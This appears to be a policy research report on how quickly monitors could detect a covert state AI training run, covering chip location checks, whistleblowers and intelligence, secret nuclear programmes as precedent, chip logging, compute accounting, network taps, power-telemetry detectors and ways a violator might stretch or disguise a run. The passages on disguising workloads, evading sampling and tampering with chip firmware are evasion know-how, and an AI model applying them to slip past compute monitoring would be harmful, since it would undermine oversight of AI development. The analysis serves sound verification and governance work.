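Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act concern chips exported from now on or already owned by a cooperative customer. A smuggler who already has a chip has no reason to install tracking software on it. A missing response would be informative only if a register showed that the chip should be responding, and no such register exists for most chips sold before 2026.

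A Chinese project that needed 50,000 H100-equivalents could probably find them in the country's existing stock, without importing another chip. IFP estimated that China had roughly one million H20s in 2025, nearly all of them legally bought. Huawei had dies from TSMC and had stockpiled more than a year's supply of high-speed memory, because an American plan to restrict it leaked nearly six months before the rule took effect. Monitors watching the border would not detect a project that used this stock. They would have to start from a declaration of existing chips and check samples of it, which requires China's consent.

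Chips made in China fall outside American law as well. Monitors outside the country can estimate production by tracking imports of memory and manufacturing equipment, or by taking finished products apart, as TechInsights did. These methods give a rough national total at best, with an error far larger than the number of chips in one cluster. An accurate count would need inspectors in the factories.

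The American bills also don't apply to chips that stay in the United States. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to cover those too, and the Chip Security Act would give China no way of knowing whether the US government had set some aside.

Developers can also use chips for forbidden work without moving them. In his opening statement at the December hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would all pass a location check. The Commerce Department has issued new rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is implementing, but enforcing them requires knowing who is renting the chips and what for. Logs kept on the chips could help with that if someone has the right to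 read them.

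## What intelligence services and insiders can learn, judged by past secret programmes

If a state trains on chips it already owns, in a data centre that is already running, satellite images and chip registers reveal almost nothing. The state still needs engineers, researchers and managers, who talk, send messages and store files.

A human source with access to a secret project can covertly pass information to a foreign intelligence service. A whistleblower can report the project to monitors or the press on his or her own initiative. Interception can capture calls and messages, such as a supplier asking where to send a large order of networking cable. Hacking can reveal more than any of these, because an intruder in the developer's network could read the training logs, which record how many chips are working and for how long.

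Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists eight methods for detecting or deterring covert projects and ranks them informally by cost and benefit. Whistleblowers come first, followed by intelligence gathering. Scher distinguishes monitoring organisations and people already known to be capable of a violation from searching for unidentified ones. Monitoring is much easier because an agency can follow a known developer's messages, hiring and chip rentals, whereas a search for an unknown project has to begin with a guess about who might be running it.

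Human sources have already revealed one disputed training run. Six people familiar with the matter told The Information, a technology news site, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was training its next major model on thousands of banned Nvidia chips (The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*). They said dealers had taken servers apart in Southeast Asia, moved them through customs under false pretences and reassembled them in China. A US official also told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's best chip (ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*).

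The sources described the run as still in progress, so it was detected before training ended. But the start date isn't public, and a company evading export controls through a chain of dealers exposes itself to more people than a government project would.

### What a treaty could add

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All three rely on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. They need no new hardware, so states could use them at short notice. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect whistleblowers and interviews to be critical if states need verification in the near future.

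Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence services as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they feel. Interviews depend on how well people can lie. Intelligence services can work without the other side's consent, but third countries find it hard to check the services' reports. A violator could also limit the project to a small group of vetted people and keep them under surveillance.

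A formal whistleblower programme would try to make reporting easier. In Baker and colleagues' version, monitors meet employees regularly and in person, which makes it harder for a state to block communication between them. Employees can also see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared. An engineer who knows that a cluster was busy in March could then notice if the employer had declared it idle.

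Scher suggests offering whistleblowers financial rewards, and asylum for them and their families. The model for the rewards is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the agency collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For an engineer in an authoritarian state, asylum would probably matter more than the money.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for interviews because it gives inspectors the right to question staff at a facility. Inconsistent answers could reveal a violation even if nobody intends to confess. Better lie detection would help, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, and Baker and colleagues recommend against developing better technology because governments could abuse it.

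Most of these measures need the suspected state's cooperation, so for now monitors would have to rely only on national intelligence and on whistleblowers who have no programme to protect them.

### Why the number of people matters

The chance that somebody reveals a project grows with the number of people who know about it and with the time they have known. Suppose that each person has the same small chance *p* of revealing it in any month, and that people act independently. Then

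chance of at least one disclosure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(people × months).

The exponent is the number of person-months of knowledge, so doubling the staff has the same effect as doubling the duration. The table uses an invented *p* of 1 in 10,000 per month. For comparison, Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

| People who know | Over a 4-month run | Over 18 months of preparation and training |
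|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 9% |
| 300 | 11% | 42% |
| 1,250 | 39% | 89% |

The results depend heavily on *p*, which no one has measured well. With 300 people and 18 months, a *p* ten times lower gives a chance of about 5 per cent, and a *p* ten times higher gives more than 99 per cent. The formula is more useful for comparing projects. A project that 300 people know about for 18 months is as exposed as one that 1,350 people know about for four months.

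Counting the people who know is also difficult. The contributor lists leave out builders, maintenance staff and suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty, lists heating and cooling technicians and hardware vendors among the many people whom monitors could ask about a data centre. Most of them would know that the building exists, which helps monitors if the building is secret. But if the state has switched a known data centre to secret work, a cooling technician sees nothing new. Even a researcher on the model might not know whether the government had declared it.

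People also do not act independently. A state that screens its staff and threatens their families lowers *p* for everyone at once, while an alarming result during training could push several people to speak in the same week.

### Five secret nuclear facilities

Secret nuclear programmes offer the best record of how long states have hidden large technical projects from foreign intelligence services. The table covers five cases. Several dates are approximate, and lags are measured from the start of construction, or for Iraq from the start of the programme.

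| Facility | Work began | First known intelligence | Public disclosure | Operating at disclosure? | Lag to first intelligence | Lag to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran (enrichment) | About 2001 | Reportedly before August 2002 | August 2002 | No | Under 1.5 years | About 1.5 years |
| Fordow, Iran (enrichment) | 2006, after earlier work in 2002–2004 | About 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | No | About a year or less | About 3 years |
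| Al Kibar, Syria (reactor) | 2001 | 2005 for a suspected project, 2007 for a reactor | April 2008 | No, Israel had destroyed it | 4 to 6 years | About 7 years |
| Yongbyon, North Korea (enrichment hall) | April 2009 | None known before disclosure | November 2010 | Yes, according to North Korea | Up to 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| Iraq (enrichment programme) | About 1982 | 1991 for its main method | 1991 | Partly, before the war | About 9 years | About 9 years |

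In the summer of 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an umbrella organisation of dissident groups, revealed the enrichment site at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak, according to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*. The Natanz plant was still under construction.

Iran built Fordow under a mountain near Qom, and the public first learned of it in 2009, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about the site in a letter that September. Days later the American, British and French leaders announced it, and US officials said they had been watching it for several years. Iran had not yet installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

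American officials say construction of the Syrian reactor began in 2001. By 2005 they had signs that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on something in the region, but they did not identify a reactor until they got photographs from inside the building in the spring of 2007. Israel destroyed it that September, and the United States published its evidence the following April. Before the strike, an Israeli special unit reportedly went to the site to collect environmental samples, according to The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility*.

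North Korea revealed its enrichment hall by showing it to visiting American experts in November 2010. Its officials told them that work had begun in April 2009 and that the plant had just started running. Many analysts doubt that North Korea could have built it so quickly without practising elsewhere, so the enrichment programme probably stayed hidden for longer than those 19 months.

Iraq started its secret enrichment work after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the decade, and Western governments suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb. Its main enrichment method used large electromagnets, and it had a few of these machines running by 1990, but outsiders discovered the method only after the 1991 Gulf War.

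The median lag to public disclosure is about three years (range 1.5 to nine years). The median lag to first intelligence is at most about 19 months (range a year or less to nine years). Only the lag to first intelligence is comparable to detection lag, because the public may learn of a site long after monitors do.

With only five cases, changing one date can change the median a lot. If Iran began building Fordow in the second half of 2007, as it said, the median lag to disclosure falls to about two years. If the count starts with the earlier work in 2002, that median rises to about seven years, and the median lag to first intelligence rises to at least four.

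The list also leaves out any facility that nobody has found. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failures in the strongest system of nuclear inspections, which the IAEA has used since the 1990s in states that accept wider access, but that finding cannot account for undetected failures. After Fordow, the IAEA was especially concerned that similar plants remained undisclosed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10*. The true median could therefore be longer than three years, as with the chip diversions.

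Inspections alone did not produce the short lags. Baker concludes that an earlier system, focused on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Inspectors depend on national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites, for voluntary tips about where else to look. This suggests that under a treaty on training runs, the right to inspect declared data centres would do little to find a hidden one unless some state also shared its intelligence.

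### Why nobody can be sure when intelligence services first knew

Agencies rarely say when they learned of a site, since the date could help the other side identify their source. They may also prefer to keep watching. Western governments held their evidence on Fordow for years and released it when they thought disclosure would be useful. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), however, suggested that intelligence agencies might want to signal to Iran that they already knew of sites it could use for future enrichment.

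"First intelligence" is also ambiguous. For Al Kibar, it could mean the first report of Syrian contacts with North Korea, the first picture in which an analyst noticed the building, or the photographs that showed a reactor. These events are years apart. Detection lag ends with the first one that raised suspicion, in 2005, although nobody could have acted on it then.

Iranian dissidents also have a reason to say they discovered Natanz, and an agency that missed a site has a reason to claim afterwards that it knew. For these reasons, the lags to first intelligence in the table are rough, and the public dates are only upper limits on when the best-informed government knew.

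### What carries over to AI

The nuclear lags run from the start of construction, so they compare best with a state that builds a new data centre. In that case, a signal must arrive by a deadline between months 15 and 33 to be useful. A lag of 19 months would be too long for a project as fast as Abilene but short enough for most slower projects.

The Yongbyon hall is the closest match to an AI training site in a converted building. North Korea put the centrifuges inside an existing fuel plant, at a complex that foreign satellites had watched for decades, and nobody publicly identified the hall before the official tour. Monitors have at most seven months with a converted building, so even if the United States had secretly found the hall halfway through those 19 months, it would have been too late.

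Lags will probably be shorter for AI. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier, few enough for an agency to notice when several prominent ones stop publishing or change employers. A secret project also needs thousands of scarce chips, and each purchase involves people who might talk.

Insiders' motives may also help. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, that many potential sources feel conflicted about their work on AI and fear what it may lead to. Mulligan thinks some of them would respond more to a promise of careful development than to an appeal to national rivalry. The draft treaty also anticipates whistleblowers, because states would probably sign one only if concern about AI were already widespread, and some people working on a secret project would share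 that concern.

Secret AI training runs may take longer to detect than secret nuclear programmes because they leave no comparable physical traces. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) explains that enrichment and reprocessing can release traces of uranium compounds or radioactive gas, some of which persist long enough to reveal past work. If a data centre's owner has deleted the logs and moved the chips to ordinary work, inspectors who arrive a year later cannot take any sample that shows what ran there.

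This advantage for nuclear monitors is limited, however. The National Academies also note that finding an unknown source is much harder than sampling around a suspected one, and that the IAEA had judged wide-area sampling too expensive. Spies, defectors and satellites usually had to provide the first clue, and they could do the same for a data centre.

A larger difference is that a data centre looks like ordinary industry. Workers who handle uranium in a guarded tunnel know the project is unusual, whereas an electrician fitting out a server hall may have done the same job for a bank. Scher judges that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical presence. Fewer people therefore know enough to raise the alarm, and they know it for less time. Iraq's programme employed thousands over most of a decade,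 while a final training run of a few months may need a few hundred people.

Automation could reduce that number further. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a blog post that does not claim to be rigorous, argues that a very small group of researchers could direct thousands of AI workers. Their owner could monitor these workers completely, erase their memories and prevent them from leaving, at little cost. Baker and colleagues agree that automation would weaken the methods that depend on people, but expect humans to remain as leaders and to build and maintain data centres. They also suggest training AI engineers to report violations, though a state could remove that behaviour. In the table above, cutting the number of people from 300 to 50 lowers the chance of a disclosure over 18 months from 42 to 9 per cent.

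AI also helps the state protect its secrets. Mulligan expects cameras, facial recognition and small drones to make it much harder for intelligence officers to meet their sources. A state could also generate so many fake calls that interception becomes useless unless a human source can say which calls are real. Mulligan still argues that human sources will become more valuable, because other kinds of collection will be easier to imitate and deceive. Each source may become more valuable, but detection lag also depends on how quickly an agency can recruit one, and recruitment will probably take longer.

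A whistleblower also has to be believed. The blog post points out that the public might dismiss a researcher's warning about a secret breakthrough as more AI hype. Commenters add that internal documents or model outputs would make the claim more credible, and that a developer could spread false leaks beforehand to discredit a true one. An intelligence service that already knows the developer's staff and projects could judge such a warning better than a newspaper could.

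*Additional research for plan a* reports that members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has tried to model covert AI projects, had different intuitions about detecting them and remain substantially uncertain. For a new site, the nuclear record supports a first guess of one to three years before any intelligence arrives, with a real chance of a much longer lag. None of the five cases closely matches an existing data centre switched to a secret run. An intelligence service that already had a source on the developer's staff, or access to its network, could learn of the run within days. A service that began recruiting after the run started would need unusual luck to find out within four months. Outside analysts can seldom tell which position a government is in.

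## Auditing declared data centres: how quickly checks would find a hidden run

A secret run inside a known data centre is the hardest kind to find from outside. An agreement that let inspectors into the building would make such a run easier to find, because they could examine the machines. How soon they found it would depend on how often they inspected and whether they could trust the records they were shown.

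### Chips that log their own work

Much of the later work on such checks builds on Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model from DeepMind. During training, each chip holds a piece of the model in its memory, and a copy of that piece can later identify the run it came from. The proposal works in six steps:

1. Governments keep a directory of who owns every AI chip and update it when owners sell or scrap one.
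2. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) pauses the chip and copies the piece of the model in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip stores a hash, a short code that in practice matches only that copy.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering, either on site or at a neutral place.
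5. For every hash, the developer must produce the matching copy and the transcript of the run that created it.
6. Inspectors re-run a few short stretches of the training to test the transcript, then check whether the run obeyed the rules.

The re-running happens on a sealed cluster that both sides trust and that outputs only the result, so inspectors never see the developer's data or model. A state that hid a run would have to explain its hashes with a false transcript or refuse to explain them, and Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt.

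### How many chips to inspect

As in the search for missing chips, inspectors can check a random sample, because a single chip from the hidden run is enough to expose it. If they choose from a large stock,

chance of a catch = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

where *f* is the share of the chips that took part in the hidden run and *n* is the number inspected. If 1 per cent of the chips took part, 300 inspections give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If 0.1 per cent took part, inspectors need about 3,000. As a rule of thumb, a 95 per cent chance takes 3/*f* inspections, and a 99 per cent chance takes about half as many again.

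If the state in the worked example hid its run at Abilene, where it would take up 5 per cent of the chips, inspectors would need to check only 59 chips.

Shavit's formula also allows for chips that took part but have not yet saved a copy. If each chip saves one copy every ten days on average, about 5 per cent of the participating chips will have nothing in their logs after a month. That raises the number of inspections needed from 300 to about 315.

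Inspectors have more work when they must cover the whole world. Shavit considered a run of about 10^25 FLOP hidden somewhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A 90 per cent chance of catching it within 30 days of its end would take about 232,000 inspections a year. Assuming one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that means 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A run ten times larger needs about a tenth as many inspections, so the scheme works best for high thresholds.

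### The audit interval sets the lag

The formula gives the chance that an audit finds the run, but the lag depends on when the audit takes place. If the run starts at a random point between two regular audits, the average wait for the next audit is half the interval between them, as with location checks.

| Audit interval | Average wait from the start of the run | Chance that an audit falls during a four-month run | Chance for a one-month run |
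|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 6 weeks | 100% | 33% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 67% | 17% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 33% | 8% |

The hashes stay on the chips, so an annual audit would still find a run that had ended, but the state would already have its model. A state that knew the schedule could start just after an audit, which would double the average wait for detection.

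Inspectors could avoid a fixed schedule by checking a few chips every day. Suppose they checked ten a day at a site where 5 per cent of the chips were in the hidden run. With one saved copy every ten days, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of reaching a chip with an incriminating hash within two weeks.

Whether that hash is incriminating depends on the rule. If the state has to report every run, a hash without a transcript is suspicious from the first day. If the agreement only bans runs above a limit, a copy saved before the run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the state can truthfully describe it as part of a smaller run. In the worked example, the state trains with twice the permitted 10^26 FLOP, so it crosses the limit two months into the four-month run. Monthly audits would find proof about two and a half months after the run starts, on average. Shavit suggests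 that inspectors who want to catch a run before it ends should set their target at a fraction of the limit and sample continuously.

### When the sampling formula fails

The formula assumes a complete list of chips, intact logs and a random sample. Chips that are missing from the list, as in the diversion cases, or exempt from logging cannot be selected. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and concluded that some chips would have to go without logging for now. If the hidden run used only those chips, *f* would be zero among the rest, and no number of inspections would find the run.

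The logs are reliable only if the owner cannot secretly replace the firmware. Shavit expected a determined state to be able to defeat a chip's protections, but hoped that inspectors would notice the physical damage. Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about the chips themselves, judging the security features of the current and next generations unlikely to be robust. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

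Inspectors must also be able to recognise a false transcript. Shavit left this as an open problem, and researchers had already broken an earlier method for proving how a developer trained a model. Honest transcripts are difficult to check too, because two runs of the same training code give slightly different results, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match. Baker and colleagues list further tests, such as checking that a model remembers the data it saw most recently, but researchers have tried these only in limited experiments.

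The sample is random only if inspectors choose the serial numbers and the owner produces those exact chips promptly. An owner who decides which racks the inspectors visit can keep them away from the hidden run.

### Checking that the chip-hours add up

Compute accounting relies less on the chips' own records. Inspectors measure how long the chips were working, for example with an electricity meter on the supply to each server. They then work out how much of that time the declared work explains:

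chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (FLOP per hour at rated speed × utilisation)

Any remaining chip-hours could have gone into a hidden run. The main difficulty is utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the code.

Suppose a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents declares 30 days of training at 40 per cent utilisation, which accounts for all 72 million of its chip-hours. If its engineers actually reached 50 per cent, the declared work took only 57.6 million. The other 14.4 million, a fifth of the total, could perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP a month, enough to finish a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP in 12 days or one of 10^26 FLOP in just under four months.

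Inspectors could instead assume that every operator runs its chips as efficiently as possible. Honest operators with slower code would then be unable to explain all their chip-hours and would set off false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest offering those operators technical help. Inspectors would also have to re-run samples of the declared work, because an operator could otherwise claim to have done more than it did.

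With monthly accounts, a large discrepancy would show up an average of two weeks after the run began. A discrepancy smaller than the accounting error would not show up. A hidden run on 5 per cent of Abilene's chips is well within an error of a fifth, so compute accounting would probably miss it, though a random check of 59 chips would find it. Accounting works better at small sites, where a hidden run has to use a large share of the chips.

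Cloud providers could do a simpler version now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they calculate each customer's FLOP from billing records and logs of which chips the customer used, multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, utilisation and active time. Providers would need to share information, since a customer could split a run across several of them. The method could expose a customer who deceived the provider, but not a government that controlled the provider and its records.

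### Recording the traffic

A network tap is a device that reads the data passing through a cable. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so their traffic contains evidence of what they are computing. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which taps record random samples of this traffic and inspectors compare them with the declared work.

The volume of data makes this difficult. Links between individual chips carry terabytes per second through proprietary hardware that manufacturers would have to redesign. Links between servers carry roughly 100 gigabytes per second, which is easier to handle but reveals less, and a tap that stored everything would still fill a one-terabyte drive about every ten seconds. Baker and colleagues also say that no one has worked out how to show from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

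*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that taps the data centre's connection to the outside world. The device computes hashes of everything that enters or leaves, while the operator stores the data. An auditor can later demand any part of the data and check it against the hashes. The device doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Fibre-optic splitters send the same light signal to each side, so the operator can confirm that the auditor receives only hashes.

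This design makes it harder to take the results of a hidden run out of the building unnoticed, but it doesn't detect the run. The first signal could come after training has ended, when the state tries to move the model out. If the model stayed in the building, there might be no signal.

Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a closer check. Taps would cover the outside connections of each group of servers. Auditors would pick records at random, and the operator would have to supply the data needed to repeat the work on isolated computers and compare the outputs. An operator who could not supply the data would fail immediately. A mismatch would lead to an investigation, because faulty equipment could also cause one. Auditors could recheck old records with better software, so an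 operator who used a trick that works today would risk being caught later.

The lag would depend on how many records auditors sampled each day, as it does with chips. The system also needs constant guards or cameras on site, and it works only if almost everything leaving a group of servers can be recomputed from what went in. Cankaya asks readers how feasible that is, since much of the traffic is unrelated to running models.

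### Recognising training from power readings

Inspectors could also look for training directly, without checking every declared job. AI chips report telemetry, such as power draw, and software can learn to recognise training from these readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested this on nine GPU models from four generations, over five rounds of improving both the detector and the attempts to evade it. The detector told training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. When the operator disguised the workloads, accuracy on the most challenging ones fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.

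*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* supports the same conclusion with smaller tests, run on a single GPU. A detector whose only examples of training runs came from Meta's Llama models also identified training of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, and distinguished both from inference.

These readings come from chips that the operator controls, so a meter outside the operator's reach would be easier to trust. Until recently, there was little evidence on how well such a meter would work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms, but two papers from the autumn now give figures.

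Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole site. Their detector looks for the swings in power that training causes about once a second, and tracks their frequency as it changes. With readings at least twice a second, it found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The strongest disguise they tried hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but the detector caught at least 87 per cent of these runs within a day.

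If the windows were independent, a day of monitoring would have caught practically every run. The shortfall suggests that a run missed in one window tends to be missed in the next, so further days of monitoring may help less than the first. The day-long test also had a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Inspectors watching 100 sites at that rate would still get about 36 false alarms a year.

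The disguise would also slow the state down. In small-scale training, disguised runs needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. At that rate, a four-month run would take about 8 to 15 months on the same chips, giving every other detection method more time to find it.

Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, and other work with a regular cycle can also trigger the detector. In their model of a full site, the main job used 90 per cent of the AI power, so the results are little guide to whether the detector would find a run on 5 per cent of Abilene. A site meter would also be of limited use where the operator had declared a training run, because that run would produce the rhythm anyway. It would be most useful at sites that are supposed to do no large-scale training.

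A sensor on each chip could give more detail. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current during the declared work. A detector then raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

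A three-second delay is negligible beside a run of several months, but at the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising alarms together, as would happen in a large hidden run.

The method also depends on what the reference recording contains. When Kimpson left a type of declared work out of it, the detector raised almost constant alarms, which made the fault obvious. When the recording contained some training, the detector could miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips were doing during the recording, and one test on one chip doesn't show how hard that would be across a whole site.

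### Reporting deadlines in force

Existing laws rely on developers to report their own training runs, so they cannot reveal a hidden run. Their deadlines do show how quickly governments expect to hear about runs that developers don't hide.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP | Two weeks after the model reaches the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will | Before or during training |
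| California's SB 53 | A public report on a new model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | By the day of release | After training |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | After an incident, usually once the model exists |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | After an incident, usually once the model exists |

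Only the EU law requires notice of the training itself. Developers allocate chips to a large run long before it starts, so they usually know in advance that it will pass the threshold, and the two-week deadline can expire before training begins. Even a developer that waited until the threshold would have to report early in a large run. At a steady pace, xAI would have passed 10^25 FLOP on the third day of Grok 3's 90-day run, so notice would have been due by around day 17. Monthly audits, a demanding schedule, would reach such a run after 15 days on average, which is about as quick. A smaller run could end before a late notice arrived, since 10^25 FLOP takes three days on 100,000 H100-equivalents.

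New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but training a large model is not an incident under either law, so these deadlines don't determine how soon the state would learn of a hidden run. Both laws and the EU law apply to companies, so a government that trained a model for its own secret use would fall outside them. The EU law also exempts AI systems used only for military or national security purposes.

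### How long the equipment would take to install

A treaty could require monthly audits from its first day, but most of the equipment described here does not yet exist in a form that two rival states would accept. Power meters are the closest to ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as usable now for coarse detection and, when combined with other signals, in the near term for identifying AI work. A site needs only a few meters at its main supply, so installing them would probably take months, mostly to agree on who makes and guards them.

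Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to build a demonstration version of their boundary tap in a few months. Testing it against skilled attackers and producing enough for every site would come afterwards. They want the later system to be deployable in "weeks or months, not years", but this is a design requirement and they have no trial to support it. They also aim to keep the cost below 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent.

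Sensors on individual chips would take longer. Baker and colleagues note that precise accounting might need a sensor on every AI chip, so millions would have to be made and fitted, although one per rack would be enough if inspectors accepted larger errors. A site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If technicians fitted sensors to 100 servers a day, a rate assumed here for illustration, one site would take about four months.

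Logging inside the chips would probably come last, because manufacturers would have to build in stronger security and inspectors would have to exempt old chips or wait for owners to replace them. A reasonable guess is a few months for site meters and audits of billing records, one to two years for taps and server sensors, and several years for chips whose logs a rival state would trust. Until the taps and sensors were in place, inspectors at a declared site would depend mainly on meters, visits, staff interviews and the operator's own records. An operator who used only a small part of a large site for a hidden run could probably finish it before any of these checks exposed it.

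## What happens when a run is stretched or split up

Satellites cannot reliably recognise sites below about 10 megawatts, and compute accounting cannot detect a hidden run smaller than the accounting error. A state could try to stay under these limits by using fewer chips for longer or by dividing the work among many small sites. Both choices have drawbacks, and whether they lower the total chance of discovery depends on how quickly the detection rate falls as a site gets smaller.

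### Fewer chips for longer

Half the chips take twice as long to do the same run, so 25,000 H100-equivalents would need eight months for the worked example's run instead of four. To see what this does to the chance of discovery, let the monthly detection rate vary with the size of the cluster:

detection rate = *k* × size^*a*

Here *k* is a constant and *a* measures how strongly the rate depends on size. If *a* is 0, monitors find small clusters as easily as large ones. If *a* is 1, halving the cluster halves the rate. The violator's total exposure is the rate multiplied by the length of the run, and run length is proportional to 1/size, so

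total exposure ∝ size^*a* × 1/size = size^(*a* − 1).

Stretching therefore helps the violator only if *a* is above 1, that is, if halving the chips more than halves the detection rate. The table illustrates this with the invented rate of 5 per cent a month for the original cluster. The chance of discovery during the run is 1 − e^(−exposure).

| *a* | 50,000 H100-equivalents, 4 months | 25,000, 8 months | 12,500, 16 months |
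|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 25% | 34% |
| 1 | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 5% |

Nobody has measured *a*, and it almost certainly differs between methods. These are rough judgements based on how each method works:

| Method | Likely value of *a* | Effect of stretching on exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, site well above 10 megawatts | Near 0 | Rises |
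| Satellites, site close to 10 megawatts | Well above 1 | Falls |
| Staff who might talk | Between 0 and 1 | Rises |
| Random chip checks at a declared data centre | About 1 | Little change |
| Compute accounting at a declared data centre | Well above 1 near the accounting error | Falls |

The value for staff is below 1 because a project needs about the same research staff whether it trains on 25,000 chips or 50,000. For random checks, half as many chips are in use on any given day, but inspectors have twice as many days to pick one of those chips.

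The formula leaves out preparation, which is easier for the violator with fewer chips. At 2,400 chips an order, the size of one known smuggling deal, a 25,000-chip cluster takes 11 orders instead of 21. But construction would take nearly as long, since Horinger took 20 months to open with only 19,000 H100-equivalents.

But stretching a run can help the monitors, because the time they need to confirm a finding doesn't grow with the run. In the worked example, preparation and training take 18 months and the monitors need 21, so their finding comes three months after training ends. With half the chips, preparation and training take 22 months, and the same finding comes a month before training ends. The first signal might come later for a smaller cluster, but the monitors would still be in time if that delay were less than a month.

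The effect is larger for a data centre already in operation, where monitors have no building phase to watch. If confirmation takes five months, the first signal must arrive within the first five months of a ten-month run, or the first 15 months of a 20-month run, to be confirmed before the run ends. Doubling the run's length triples the time in which a first signal is useful, so stretching helps the violator only if *a* is above about 1.6.

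### The longest run worth doing

A developer that stretches a run too far ends up with an outdated model, because a rival could start later, with better chips and algorithms, and finish first. Epoch AI's formula for the longest sensible run, published in 2022, turns this into a limit:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency, and spending on AI development. If software efficiency triples every year, g_S = ln 3, or about 1.1.

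The limit arises because a developer can choose when to start. If the run has to finish by a fixed deadline, each month of waiting makes it more productive but leaves less time for it. With a combined growth rate *g*, a run that starts after a wait of *w* and ends at deadline *D* achieves an amount proportional to e^(*g**w*) × (*D* − *w*). This is greatest when the run's length, *D* − *w*, equals 1/*g*. A developer planning a longer run would achieve more by starting later.

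*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) applies the formula to present conditions and to a treaty that slows progress. The growth rates under the treaty come from correspondence with the drafters of the proposed treaty that would register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The last two rows of the table modify Rahman's figures so that the treaty slows growth in chips and budgets but not in software.

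| Conditions | Hardware (per year) | Software (per year) | Spending (per year) | Longest sensible run |
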